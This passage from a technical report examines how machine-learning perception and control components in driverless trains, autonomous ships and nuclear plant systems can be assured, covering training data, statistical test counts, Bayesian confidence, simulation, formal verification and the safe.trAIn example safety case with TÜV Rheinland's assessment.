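| FRSign (2020) | 105,352 images | French signals, with many nearly identical frames |
| GERALD (2023) | 5,000 images | German signals |
| OSDaR23 (2023) | 1,534 multi-sensor frames | 20 types of object, all recorded in Hamburg in one month |
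| RailGoerl24 (2024) | 12,205 images | Staged scenes with people and bicycles at one test centre |
| OSDaR26 (2026) | 15,646 multi-sensor frames | More and longer recordings in the style of OSDaR23 |
| RAIL-BENCH objects and rails (2026) | 2,500 images | Frames chosen by hand for variety |
| DB InfraGO (2026) | 88 minutes | Over 7 million labels, available on request |

A multi-sensor frame combines everything the sensors recorded at one moment. OSDaR26 has fewer frames than the 21,600 combinations counted above, so it could not cover them all even if every frame showed a different one. RailGoerl24 is valuable because it shows people in dangerous positions, but *Görlitz Rail Test Center CV Dataset 2024 (RailGoerl24)* lists only one recording day, 24 April 2024, so the data set does not cover different seasons.

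The European research project R2DATO has added to this supply of data. *Complete Data Annotation* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes the project's labelling work, which covers more than 15 types of object and includes bad weather, but recommends more variety in places and operations. R2DATO's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) presents an open collection for training and comparing perception systems, and reports that standardised open data on rare, safety-critical events is still lacking.

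Maritime developers also have public images, but many were taken from the wrong viewpoint. SeaShips (2018) has 31,455 images of six types of ship, taken by cameras on shore, and 7,000 of these images are public. LaRS (2023) has just over 4,000 labelled scenes from lakes, rivers and seas, and concentrates on obstacles that a small vessel might hit. Neither would be enough for the container ship, whose cameras sit high above the water and must detect wooden boats far away.

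Public data sets are useful for research and for comparing models, but an applicant can't simply adopt one as safety evidence. Tagiew and colleagues, for instance, did not choose a particular ODD when they labelled OSDaR23. The depot train's operator would have to show that the images match its own cameras, tracks and weather, and would probably still need to record most of the data itself.

### Why accidents are missing from the data

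Dangerous events are rare because all three sectors work hard to prevent them. The 20 trains on the earlier example railway line together meet ten dangerous obstacles a year. Recording 1,000 would take 100 years, and many would be tree branches. More trains would record them faster, but only if they carry the right cameras and somebody saves the images.

Often nobody has collected sensor data from the dangerous situations that a machine learning system must handle. A railway accident report may describe an obstacle without including an image of it from the driver's position. Ships carry voyage data recorders, but these normally store radar pictures and sound from the bridge, not camera images. A nuclear plant records its sensor readings continuously, but very few of the records cover emergencies. At one reading a second, 20 years produce about 630 million records. If the plant had ten emergency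 shutdowns in that time and each gave ten minutes of useful data, only about one record in 100,000 would show a shutdown, and probably none would show a serious accident.

Developers can stage some events. The Hamburg team lit flames and made smoke for OSDaR23, and people acted out dangerous scenes on a closed site for RailGoerl24. Other events are too dangerous to stage, such as a person stepping in front of a train at 100 km/h or a main pipe breaking in a working reactor.

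### Simulators and synthetic images

Nuclear developers have a good substitute in simulated data, because the industry already uses detailed plant simulations to train operators and analyse accidents. The equations for water, steam and heat are better understood than the appearance of a railway at dusk. A developer can simulate thousands of pipe breaks, varying the break's size and position and the reactor's power, and the simulator supplies the true water level as a label each time.

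A network trained on simulator data learns the simulator's errors along with the physics. If the steam pressure suddenly drops, for example, bubbles in the steam generator's water expand and the level rises for a while, even though the amount of water is falling. If the simulator gets this effect wrong, the network will estimate the level wrongly just when the operators need it. Testing the network on more data from the same simulator won't reveal the error. To find it, the developer needs measurements from experimental facilities or from the plant's few real disturbances or, failing those, data from an independently written simulator.

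Developers can create synthetic images with computer graphics, generative models or ordinary photo editing. SynDRA, a public railway data set from 2025, contains 6,572 simulated images. Walter and Hegemann consider synthetic images essential for the train inspection project because real photographs of broken parts are scarce. They also suggest attaching foreign objects to trains or damaging parts on purpose. They advise using different techniques to generate the training and test images, since otherwise the network may learn the quirks of one image generator and pass a test that contains the same quirks.

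The difference between results on synthetic and real data is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Walter and Hegemann want developers to set a limit for it in advance, but give no figure. They propose that qualified staff inspect the synthetic images, and that software measure how similar they are to real ones or try to tell the two apart. These checks are worthwhile, but an image can look convincing and still lack a detail the network relies on.

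A more direct test is to run the same network on matching synthetic and real scenes. If it finds 95 per cent of the people in simulated fog and 80 per cent in real fog, the gap is 15 percentage points. This test requires real images, but developers need synthetic data most for conditions where they have none. A small gap for people standing in fog is encouraging evidence about people lying in snow, but somebody still has to justify applying the result to them. A few staged scenes with dummies on a snowy test track would make that argument much stronger.

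## Testing the trained model and calculating what the tests show

After training, the developer runs the frozen model on examples not used in training and counts its mistakes. For the depot train's obstacle detector, one test might be one encounter with a person, animal or object on the track. A short run without mistakes proves little, because a detector that misses 1 in 20 obstacles has a 60 per cent chance of detecting ten in a row. The developer therefore has to calculate how many tests would probably expose a detector that isn't good enough.

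### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of obstacles. It detects one obstacle with probability 1 − p and, if the encounters are independent, n obstacles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence of C, a detector at the limit must have a chance of no more than 1 − C of passing every test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For the German safe.trAIn project's target of 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the developer needs 299 tests. Other targets give these numbers:

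| Failure probability to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 46,050 |

The 95 per cent means that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass the test only one time in 20, not that this detector has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

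A good detector can also fail. One that misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests, and one that misses 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. A developer who expects an occasional miss should therefore decide before testing starts to run 473 tests with one permitted failure. If the developer plans 299 tests and extends them to 473 only after a miss, a detector that misses 1 per cent of obstacles has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

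Retraining after a failure resets the count, because the new weights make it a different model. An assessor needs to know about every version tested, because repeated attempts make it more likely that one will pass by chance. If a developer tested ten versions that each missed 1 per cent of obstacles, each on a fresh set of 299, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent.

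The formula also applies separately to each part of the operational design domain for which the developer makes a claim. The pairwise scheme in the previous section had 72 combinations of conditions, so showing a 1 per cent miss rate in each would take 72 × 299 = 21,528 encounters.

To demonstrate a hazard rate, the developer needs failure-free operating hours equal to about 3 divided by the hourly rate. The strictest European railway target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which requires about three billion hours. A thousand trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 600 years to accumulate that many hours.

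Testing takes far less time if the developer stages the demands. On the example line, the target was one missed obstacle in a million hours, and each train met an obstacle every 10,000 hours. Confirming that target in service would take three million hours, nearly all of them on empty track. The trains would meet about 300 obstacles in that time, and a developer could stage that many at a test site in a few weeks. But the calculation then depends on how closely the staged obstacles resemble the real ones.

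### When the tests are not independent or not representative

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 299 images in about half a minute. If they all show the same person on the same stretch of track, the developer has tested only one encounter.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model that makes the effect measurable. Besides the failure probability p, it has a number λ, the probability that a failure comes straight after another failure. In independent tests λ equals p. Now let p be 0.01 and λ be 0.9, because a network that misses a person in one image usually misses them in the next. In this model, the chance of n successes in a row is

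(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A detector that misses 1 per cent of images would then process 299 consecutive images without a miss 73 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 3,000 images. Counting each encounter as one test is simpler, and so is deciding beforehand what counts as a miss, such as no detection while the train can still stop in time.

The tests must also resemble real operation. Engineers call the mix of demands in service the operational profile, and the formula assumes that the tests come from it at random. Developers who add extra rare and dangerous cases have to weight the results afterwards. Suppose 90 per cent of encounters happen in clear daylight, 8 per cent at dusk and 2 per cent in fog, and the detector misses 0.5, 2 and 20 per cent of them respectively. Its miss rate in service is

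0.9 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.01 per cent.

Fog accounts for 40 per cent of the misses. If fog is twice as common as the operator believed, and clear daylight correspondingly less common, the miss rate rises to 1.4 per cent even though the network has not changed. An error in the profile can therefore affect the estimated rate as much as an error in the test.

Finally, somebody has to recognise the failures. If the labeller and the network both overlook a person in an image, the test counts as a success.

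### Counting evidence from before the tests

An assessor usually has some evidence about a system before testing it, such as the record of similar systems. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this evidence as a starting belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. The assessor would normally have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than anyone can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a more realistic example of a prior belief that an assessor might be able to defend, which is 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

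Conservative Bayesian inference works from such partial statements. Of all the priors that fit the statement, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. If every test succeeds, the worst case puts all the remaining belief just above the permitted failure probability b. A detector there is bad enough to break the requirement but still good enough to pass many tests. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure probability is no more than ε, the confidence after n successes is

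θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

An assessor might already be 75 per cent confident that a detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 obstacles, when the requirement is 1 in 100. That assessor needs 204 successes instead of 299 to reach 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets the requirement. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs 83.

The saving depends on the value somebody chose for θ. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed prior and may be dangerously unsound. The conservative method does not require a complete prior, but it still needs a value for θ. An assessor whose initial confidence was 50 per cent would need 326 successes, four times as many as the more optimistic assessor. There is no accepted way to derive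 θ for a neural network from the quality of its development work. An earlier version's record is uncertain support because retraining can change any output.

Salako and Zhao also find that if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a long unbroken run of successes can eventually lower confidence in the software. After a million successes, the assessor may reasonably suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checking program overlooks failures. Allowing for the possibility that the software is fault-free keeps confidence from collapsing, but the doubt about independence still limits it. With 70 per cent initial confidence that the software is fault-free and a 10 per cent belief that failures cluster, confidence cannot exceed about 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 per cent, however long testing continues. Salako and Zhao do not allow any initial confidence that self-driving software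 is fault-free, because they expect machine learning to be imperfect. By that reasoning, a railway obstacle detector could not be given it either.

Prior evidence may be most useful for deciding how to begin operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which modest initial confidence justifies a small deployment, and safe operation of that deployment then justifies a larger one. For the depot train, this could mean running one train at 20 km/h before running a fleet at 40 km/h.

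### A statistical case for a freight train's obstacle detector

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed attempt to apply such statistics to a railway, in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They accept that a single network will miss about 4 per cent of obstacles, and look for a combination of several detectors that would still keep a driverless freight train within the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

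Their detector has three modules. Each has the learned and conventional channels proposed by Haxthausen and colleagues, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train continues only while all three modules agree, and any disagreement causes an emergency stop. Peleska and colleagues assume that obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day. If every channel fails independently, the calculation is

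- one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles, which gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour;
- three modules together miss 0.0016³, which gives (2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The hazard rate for one module alone is more than a thousand times the target, while the calculated rate for all three together is almost 300 times lower than the target. All of this improvement comes from assuming that the six channels miss obstacles independently. At two demands a day, the system can miss only about 1.2 obstacles in a million and still meet the target. If all six channels missed just one obstacle in 1,000 for the same reason, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. Showing directly that joint misses are rare enough would take tests on about 2.5 million independent obstacles with no joint miss.

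*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, an earlier paper on the same design, proposes an indirect test of independence. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, which compares observed combinations with those expected by chance, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This could reveal that the two channels work in the same way. It is weaker evidence about whether they fail together, because one channel could use a person's outline and the other movement, and both could still miss someone standing still in a dark coat at dusk. According to the paper, the sensors should detect fog and snow themselves, which also needs testing.

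This arrangement also increases false alarms. If each of the six channels independently raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of situations on clear track, the train would stop in 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent, of them. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels could later allow two out of three modules to decide.

Peleska and colleagues also calculate that the developer needs 367,702 independent images of obstacles to estimate the 4 per cent figure to within 0.1 percentage points on the unsafe side, with 99.9 per cent confidence. This is far more than 299 because the aim is to measure a rate precisely, not to rule out a much higher one. They call the independence of the images the "crucial problem", because pictures that look different to people may exercise the same parts of a network.

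Peleska and colleagues therefore prefer a method that uses the network's internal workings. It groups images into classes in which any two images are connected by a path of gradually changing images that all get the same answer from the network. The developer then tests batches of random images, each batch large enough to include every known class. In a worked example with assumed probabilities, this takes five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images. From these batches, they also estimate that any undiscovered class accounts for at most 1 image in 100,000. This is consistent with the test-count formula, since a class that common would have only about a 1 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 450,000 images.

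The hazard rate was calculated for a proposed design, using error rates that railway experts considered plausible but nobody had measured on this detector. Peleska and colleagues tested their class-finding method on handwritten digits and left railway images for later work. They acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so their case relies on UL 4600 and ISO 21448 to cover a neural network's systematic errors.

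### Testing for brittleness

Peleska and colleagues advise checking a network for brittleness before starting such a large test campaign, because if the campaign fails, the network must be retrained and tested again. A brittle network changes its answer when the image changes slightly, a weakness CENELEC describes in discussing adversarial attacks.

A robustness test takes images the network handles correctly and gradually blurs them, darkens them or adds simulated rain until the network's answer changes. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of people in clear images, 97 per cent with light blur and 70 per cent with heavy blur. The developer can then exclude heavy blur from the operational design domain and make the train slow down when the camera image becomes that blurred. A hundred altered versions of one photograph count as one encounter in the test-count formula.

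Random disturbances can miss weaknesses that a deliberate search would find. The toy detector from the first section, with the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, reports an obstacle for the input (1, 0.5). A change of size 0.7 can reverse that answer, but only about 9 per cent of random changes of this size do so. In an image with millions of values, the dangerous directions may be so rare that random testing never finds one. Search programs use the network's weights to calculate how to change the input. Developers concerned about rain and dirt need to test with realistic disturbances, and they also need the search if they are concerned about attackers.

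Scoring only the final answer can also hide that a network has learned to detect orange jackets instead of people. UL 4600 counts a correct answer reached for the wrong reason as a failure.

### Putting a ship through simulated traffic

A ship's collision-avoidance system must detect other vessels and choose a manoeuvre, and the result depends on how those vessels respond. Arranging thousands of near-collisions at sea would be slow and dangerous. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, which describes a prototype test system, argues that real trials alone cannot establish safety and that developers also need large, systematic simulation campaigns.

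**Choosing the scenarios.** Test designers can write encounters from the collision regulations, such as two ships meeting head-on or on crossing courses, or take them from recorded traffic. Bolbot (2021) considers the regulations a poor source because they contain no numerical criteria and rely on the crew's judgement, and points to data from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their positions. These records show realistic traffic, but many small wooden boats carry no transmitter, so the container ship's developer would have to add those boats to the scenarios.

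A program can also generate encounters or search for ones that go wrong. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) finds that it is still hard to produce many varied, dangerous encounters that resemble real traffic. This matters because trust in the results depends on how many scenarios the developer tests and how well they cover the possibilities, as Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues point out in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing*.

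**Scoring compliance.** The regulations tell a ship that must give way to take early and substantial action. A computer can check this only after somebody has replaced "early" and "substantial" with numbers. One way is to write each rule as a formula about how distance, course and speed change over time. For a rule that the ships must always stay at least 500 m apart, the score could be

score = smallest distance during the encounter − 500 m.

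A closest approach of 620 m scores +120 and one of 430 m scores −70, so the score measures how narrowly the ship passed or failed. Other formulas cover the manoeuvre. In a head-on meeting, for instance, both ships should turn to starboard, so a ship that turned to port would break the rule even if it kept 620 m away. The rule for a ship with right of way is harder to express, because the ship must normally hold its course but has to act if the other vessel does not give way in time. The developer and the flag administration have to agree on when it must act.

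Torben, in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, applied this kind of scoring to the collision avoidance of a small high-speed vessel. The requirements covered safe distance, mission completion and compliance with the regulations. After each simulation, a statistical model predicted the scores of untested scenarios and estimated how uncertain each prediction was, and the test program used both to choose the next scenario. The tests finished in a practical amount of time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by trying every combination. The predictions assume that similar scenarios give similar scores, which is reasonable for smooth steering but less so for a camera network that might detect a boat at one angle and miss it at a slightly different one.

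*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a search that varies the paths of three vessels to find combinations that end in a collision. The ship under test has a simplified avoidance system with a known weakness, because it deals with threats one at a time, in order of priority. Using a known weakness is a sensible way to test the search, since a search that misses it is unlikely to find unknown weaknesses.

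A search that finds no collision doesn't give a failure probability, because the test-count formula does not apply to encounters that a search program selected for being dangerous. If a system passed 4,049 encounters drawn at random from real traffic, the formula would support a failure probability of about 0.0007 per encounter. A developer needs the search to find faults and a separate random sample to estimate how often they cause failures.

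**Validating the simulator.** The ship's movements are the easiest part of the simulator to check. The developer can compare the ship's tracks during turns and emergency stops at sea with its tracks during the same manoeuvres in the simulator. If the real ship needs 500 m to complete a manoeuvre and the simulated one 450 m, the developer can correct the model or subtract 50 m from every safety margin.

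The other vessels are harder to model. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) report in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* that there was no standard for simulating ships that react to one another. They built simulated vessels that follow the traffic rules and respond to others, and tested 4,049 critical situations. Such vessels make a simulation more realistic than vessels on fixed tracks do, but a test campaign also needs some that break the rules, as real ships sometimes do.

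Many simulations also give the steering program the exact position of every vessel, which would leave the container ship's neural network out of the test. At 12 knots, the ship might easily avoid a boat if the program receives its position at 1.5 km, but hit it if the network detects it only at 400 m. The developer can feed simulated camera images to the network or add the network's measured delays and misses to the positions. Either way, the developer needs to check the simulator against recordings from the ship. The tests should also include failed cameras and lost connections, since IMO wants the procedures for entering and leaving a fallback state to be testable.

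### Random demands for nuclear protection software

Statistical testing suits a conventional reactor trip system well. The system acts only on rare demands and can start from the same state each time, so it is reasonable to treat demands as independent. A test case is a set of readings that change over time, such as falling pressure and rising temperature after a pipe break. A plant simulator can generate these readings for accidents drawn at random from an estimate of what might happen in service. The testers feed the readings to the real protection computer and check whether it trips the reactor in time.

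To support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, the system must pass 29,956 such tests. At five minutes each, they take 104 days on one test rig. Salako and Zhao discuss a protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it has no faults. If the assessor accepts the tests as independent, the conservative formula then gives 95 per cent confidence after about 21,000 successes. If a test fails, engineers normally correct the software and start again with new demands.

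The same procedure can be used to test the network that estimates water level in a steam generator. The network takes a few readings as input, and the simulator supplies the true level, so the testers can define a failure as an error of more than, say, 2 percentage points. The argument from the results is weaker for this network. Nobody could be 70 per cent confident that it is free of faults, so the prior gives the assessor much less support. If the simulator produced the training data, the tests will not reveal the simulator's own mistakes. The profile of demands is also an estimate about accidents that the plant has probably never had. Errors in that profile matter more for a network because its answers between the tested cases are harder to predict.

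### What mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range, including those that nobody tested. Take a tiny network that sets a steam generator's water valve from the water level L and the steam flow S, both in per cent:

h₁ = max(0, 40 − L)

h₂ = max(0, 50 − S)

valve opening = 40 + 2h₁ − 0.2h₂.

The operator wants proof that the valve is always at least 60 per cent open when the level is 25 per cent or lower. For levels from 0 to 25, h₁ lies between 15 and 40. For any steam flow from 0 to 100, h₂ lies between 0 and 50. The smallest possible opening is therefore 40 + 2 × 15 − 0.2 × 50 = 60 per cent. This calculation covers every combination of readings in these ranges, which no number of tests could do.

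Larger networks need more work because the simple limits become too loose. If two internal values both equal max(0, 40 − L), their difference is always zero, but a program that uses only their ranges calculates a difference between −25 and 25. Splitting the range of L in half narrows this to between −12.5 and 12.5, and further splits narrow it more. A verification program continues until it proves the property, finds an input that violates it or runs out of time. Each max(0, …) is either at zero or active, so 20 of them allow about a million patterns. The programs can rule out many patterns at once, but the work can still grow very quickly.

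*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which eight teams ran such programs on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers used hardware of equal cost and common file formats for networks and properties, and the teams had to choose their settings before the final problems became public. The common formats are also useful for assurance, because a developer can write a property once and check it with several independently written programs, which guards against a mistake in any one of them.

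This method suits a controller with a few sensor inputs much better than a camera network, partly because a full-HD colour image contains about 6.2 million numbers, compared with two in the valve example. More fundamentally, engineers can state the valve's requirement as a range of readings, but nobody can write down the range of pixel values that contains every image of a person on a track. For a camera network, a program can usually prove only that small changes to one image don't change the answer, like the certificates that the Alstom team described. A proof that no pixel change of up to 1 per cent makes the network miss a person in a grey coat doesn't cover the same person in a black coat.

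The proof for the valve assumes that the gauges are right, and it does not show that the valve's position keeps enough water in the steam generator. To show that, engineers have to combine the network with a model of the plant. The estimate of water level is harder to verify than the valve command because the true level is not among the network's inputs, so verifying its accuracy depends entirely on such a model. The proof also applies to only one set of weights, but after retraining the developer can rerun the check automatically, whereas a statistical campaign needs thousands of new tests.

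## Building the safety case and having it assessed

Test results and labelling records do not by themselves show that a train is safe. In the safety case, the developer explains what each piece of evidence supports and which assumptions it depends on. Engineers usually divide the case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that should be true, evidence is something an assessor can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. One branch for the depot train might look like this:

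| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At dusk, the detector misses no more than 1 per cent of people on the track while the train can still stop. |
| Argument | A worse detector would probably have missed at least one person in 299 independent encounters. The staged encounters resemble real ones. The train carries the same model that the developer tested. |
| Evidence | A report on 299 encounters without a miss, a comparison of the test site with the operator's tracks, and a record of the model version. |

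The statistics support only the first sentence of the argument. An assessor would probably spend more time on the second, because volunteers at a test site may stand upright in full view, whereas a real trespasser may crouch or step out from behind a mast. If the developer cannot account for this difference, the claim lacks support even though the detector passed all 299 tests.

Developers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), splitting each goal into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each one. The tree makes it easy to spot an unsupported goal, but not one that nobody thought of. Thomas and Conrad advise writing the safety case while building the system and using it to guide design decisions. The depot train's developer might then notice the lack of dusk recordings while the cameras are still at the test site.

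### Frameworks borrowed from other fields

Railway, maritime and nuclear standards give little guidance on how to argue that a learned component is safe. The IET concludes that developers can't show compliance with conventional good practice and need alternative safety arguments. Three frameworks from outside these sectors help developers make such arguments.

The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It focuses on the learned component, and its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage it provides a template argument that the developer fills in, so a requirement for the whole train leads step by step to requirements for the training images. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) describes AMLAS as generic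 because it does not start from the known weaknesses of AI. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) cites a case in which researchers applied AMLAS to a car's pedestrian detector. The argument became huge even for very restricted operating conditions, and it was unclear whether it was complete.

ANSI/UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product. The developer has to write a safety case, and the standard provides long lists of topics for the safety case to address, which makes omissions less likely. It also calls for measurements in service that show whether the safety case's claims still hold. It does not set a numerical pass mark.

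The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements existing road vehicle standards. Its AI safety lifecycle has four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verification and validation. The developer gathers evidence for the safety case in each phase. However, Zeller and Schnitzer note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements an AI system has to meet.

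A railway developer can borrow from such documents but can't rely on them alone. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), a final report for the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, explains that no ready-made set of measures corresponds to a particular safety integrity level, so each applicant must show that its own measures are effective enough. Röhrig also advises against copying acceptance criteria from driver assistance in cars or from the European aviation agency's guidance on less autonomous uses of machine learning, because an obstacle detector that replaces the train driver has a harder and more safety-critical task.

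### An example safety case for a regional train

The German safe.trAIn project applied these ideas between January 2022 and March 2025. A consortium led by Siemens developed a prototype obstacle detector for a driverless regional train, along with an example safety case. The detector had to find people on the track and large obstacles that could endanger passengers.

Safety experts derived the project's 1 per cent target from event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a missed obstacle. Testers can calculate the probability of failure on demand from recall, the share of real obstacles that the system detects:

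probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall.

A system that detects 990 of 1,000 obstacles has a recall of 0.99 and just meets the target. Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), equates the target with SIL 2, although a miss rate of 0.01 lies on the border with SIL 1.

The project did not fully adopt the method of the earlier ATO-RISK project, which can allow a weaker target if the operator regularly tests the safety barriers. Röhrig considers this allowance unsuitable for machine learning. Regular tests can reveal a relay that has broken since the last inspection, but a frozen network's errors are present from the start.

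Meller and colleagues describe five main elements of the safety argument:

- a development process designed for perception tasks
- redundant detectors that use different sensors and methods
- an understanding of why the system gives its answers
- tests with real and synthetic data
- monitoring in service

The case has two levels. The system level follows the railway standard EN 50129, with added material on machine learning. The component level has GSN trees for the learned parts, built around 22 "AI safety concerns". The project defines these as AI-specific issues that may harm a system's safety. The table groups them by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose for each:

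| Proposed evidence | AI safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Reviews, documentation and a controlled process | Inadequate operational design domain; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; too little transparency for stakeholders; untrustworthy data source; poor understanding of the data; poor model design choices |
| Measurements and checks on the data | Discriminatory bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting into training and test data |
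| Analysis and tests of the model | Overfitting and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Tests and established practice at system level | Hardware issues; integration issues; operational data issues |
| None that the project found sufficient or applied | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| None needed, according to the project | Concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer |

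The project ruled out concept drift because obstacles, such as people, will not change significantly during a train's life. Zeller and Schnitzer consider suitable methods to be available for another 17 concerns, but this does not prove that the detector is free of those problems.

### Turning a concern into a requirement

A concern such as "inaccurate labels" is too vague for an assessor to check. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore split each concern into goals for the particular application, then write requirements that the developer either meets or fails. They demonstrate this on the track detector, a neural network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. The train must locate the track to determine whether a person is on it or beside it.

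Labelling errors can arise here if one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed. Schnitzer and colleagues worry less about random slips, which networks tolerate fairly well, than about systematic errors, which can teach the network the wrong pattern. They derive five requirements:

- The labelling process follows established quality guidelines.
- Labellers are tested on their knowledge of the guidelines.
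- A person reviews more than x per cent of the labels.
- Inaccurate labels change the network's performance by no more than a limit, ε.
- Software looks for suspicious labels, and a person corrects them or removes the images.

To check the fourth requirement, the developer trains two copies of the network, one with accurate labels and one with deliberately spoiled labels. Both then process the same accurately labelled test images, and the developer checks whether

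|score with accurate labels − score with spoiled labels| ≤ ε.

The score is the mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the marked area matches the real track. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the network also marks 1,000, of which 900 are correct, the two areas together cover 1,100 pixels and the IoU is 900 / 1,100 = 0.82. If the two copies had mean scores of 0.90 and 0.88 and ε were 0.03, the developer would meet the requirement. The result applies to the network on the train only if the developer trained it in the same way as the two copies.

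A numerical requirement makes little sense for some concerns. For model design choices, for example, the requirement could be that a set number of independent experts have approved the reasons for them.

Robustness needs some requirements that are met by testing and others that are met by written argument. The developer tests the track detector under sensor noise, poor light, dirt on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track and geometric changes to the image, and sets a minimum score for each. For deliberate attacks on the network, Schnitzer and colleagues use a written argument instead of a test, because the project's risk analysis rated such attacks as extremely unlikely. This is a legitimate way to limit the work, but the safety case then depends on attacks remaining extremely unlikely for as long as the train is in service.

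For the robustness tests to be useful, the altered images must also resemble real fog or dirt, and the project could not show this for synthetic data. An assessor who accepted the robustness branch while the synthetic data branch was still open would be relying on evidence that nobody had yet justified.

### Four concerns the project could not settle

**Synthetic and real data.** The proposed requirements call for comparing the network's average performance and its internal activity on real and synthetic images. Comparing internal activity could reveal that the network processes synthetic images differently even when its scores are similar. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has sufficiently shown that there is no gap between synthetic and real data, and safe.trAIn did not show this either.

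The developer needs a method for finding corner cases, which are unusual situations within the operational design domain, and must show that the network handles them. The train must also reliably recognise situations missing from the training data. PROWL, the project's method for flagging unknown objects, picked out a shopping trolley and a signal box in examples that Zeller showed in a 2025 keynote. However, unknown objects are difficult to distinguish from harmless background, because both can look very different from one image to the next.

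A network's output can be uncertain because the operating environment is poorly defined, because the image is noisy or because its training data contained too few similar examples. The developer must show that it has dealt with each kind of uncertainty and that the train can monitor uncertainty as it runs. Zeller's slides describe a partial implementation in the part of the system that combines the detectors' outputs, but the project did not try to demonstrate that uncertainty was under control.

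To manage data drift, the developer needs a monitor that detects when conditions in service have moved away from the training data or when performance has fallen. Researchers have published methods for this, but the project did not apply them to its detector.

More work with known methods might settle much of the concern about drift, but synthetic data and corner cases look like harder research problems. All four concerns are about how far the results will hold outside the developer's data, so strong evidence elsewhere, such as excellent labels, can't make up for weak evidence on these.

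### What the assessors concluded

TÜV Rheinland helped to set the requirements for the safety case and then assessed the example. Missing test data delayed the project, so the final case was ready only near the end. According to Röhrig, the existing rules for whole railway systems still apply when some components use machine learning. But showing that the measures for those components worked was very laborious, and the project did not finish doing so.

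Röhrig found several parts of the argument unconvincing, possibly because resources and data were limited. These included the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, and the use of heatmaps to show which parts of an image most influenced the network. The meaning of a heatmap depends heavily on who interprets it. Röhrig also found it unclear whether the tests were representative and numerous enough. Zeller and Schnitzer consider suitable methods available for explainability, among other concerns, so the developers and the assessor evidently disagreed about how much such methods prove.

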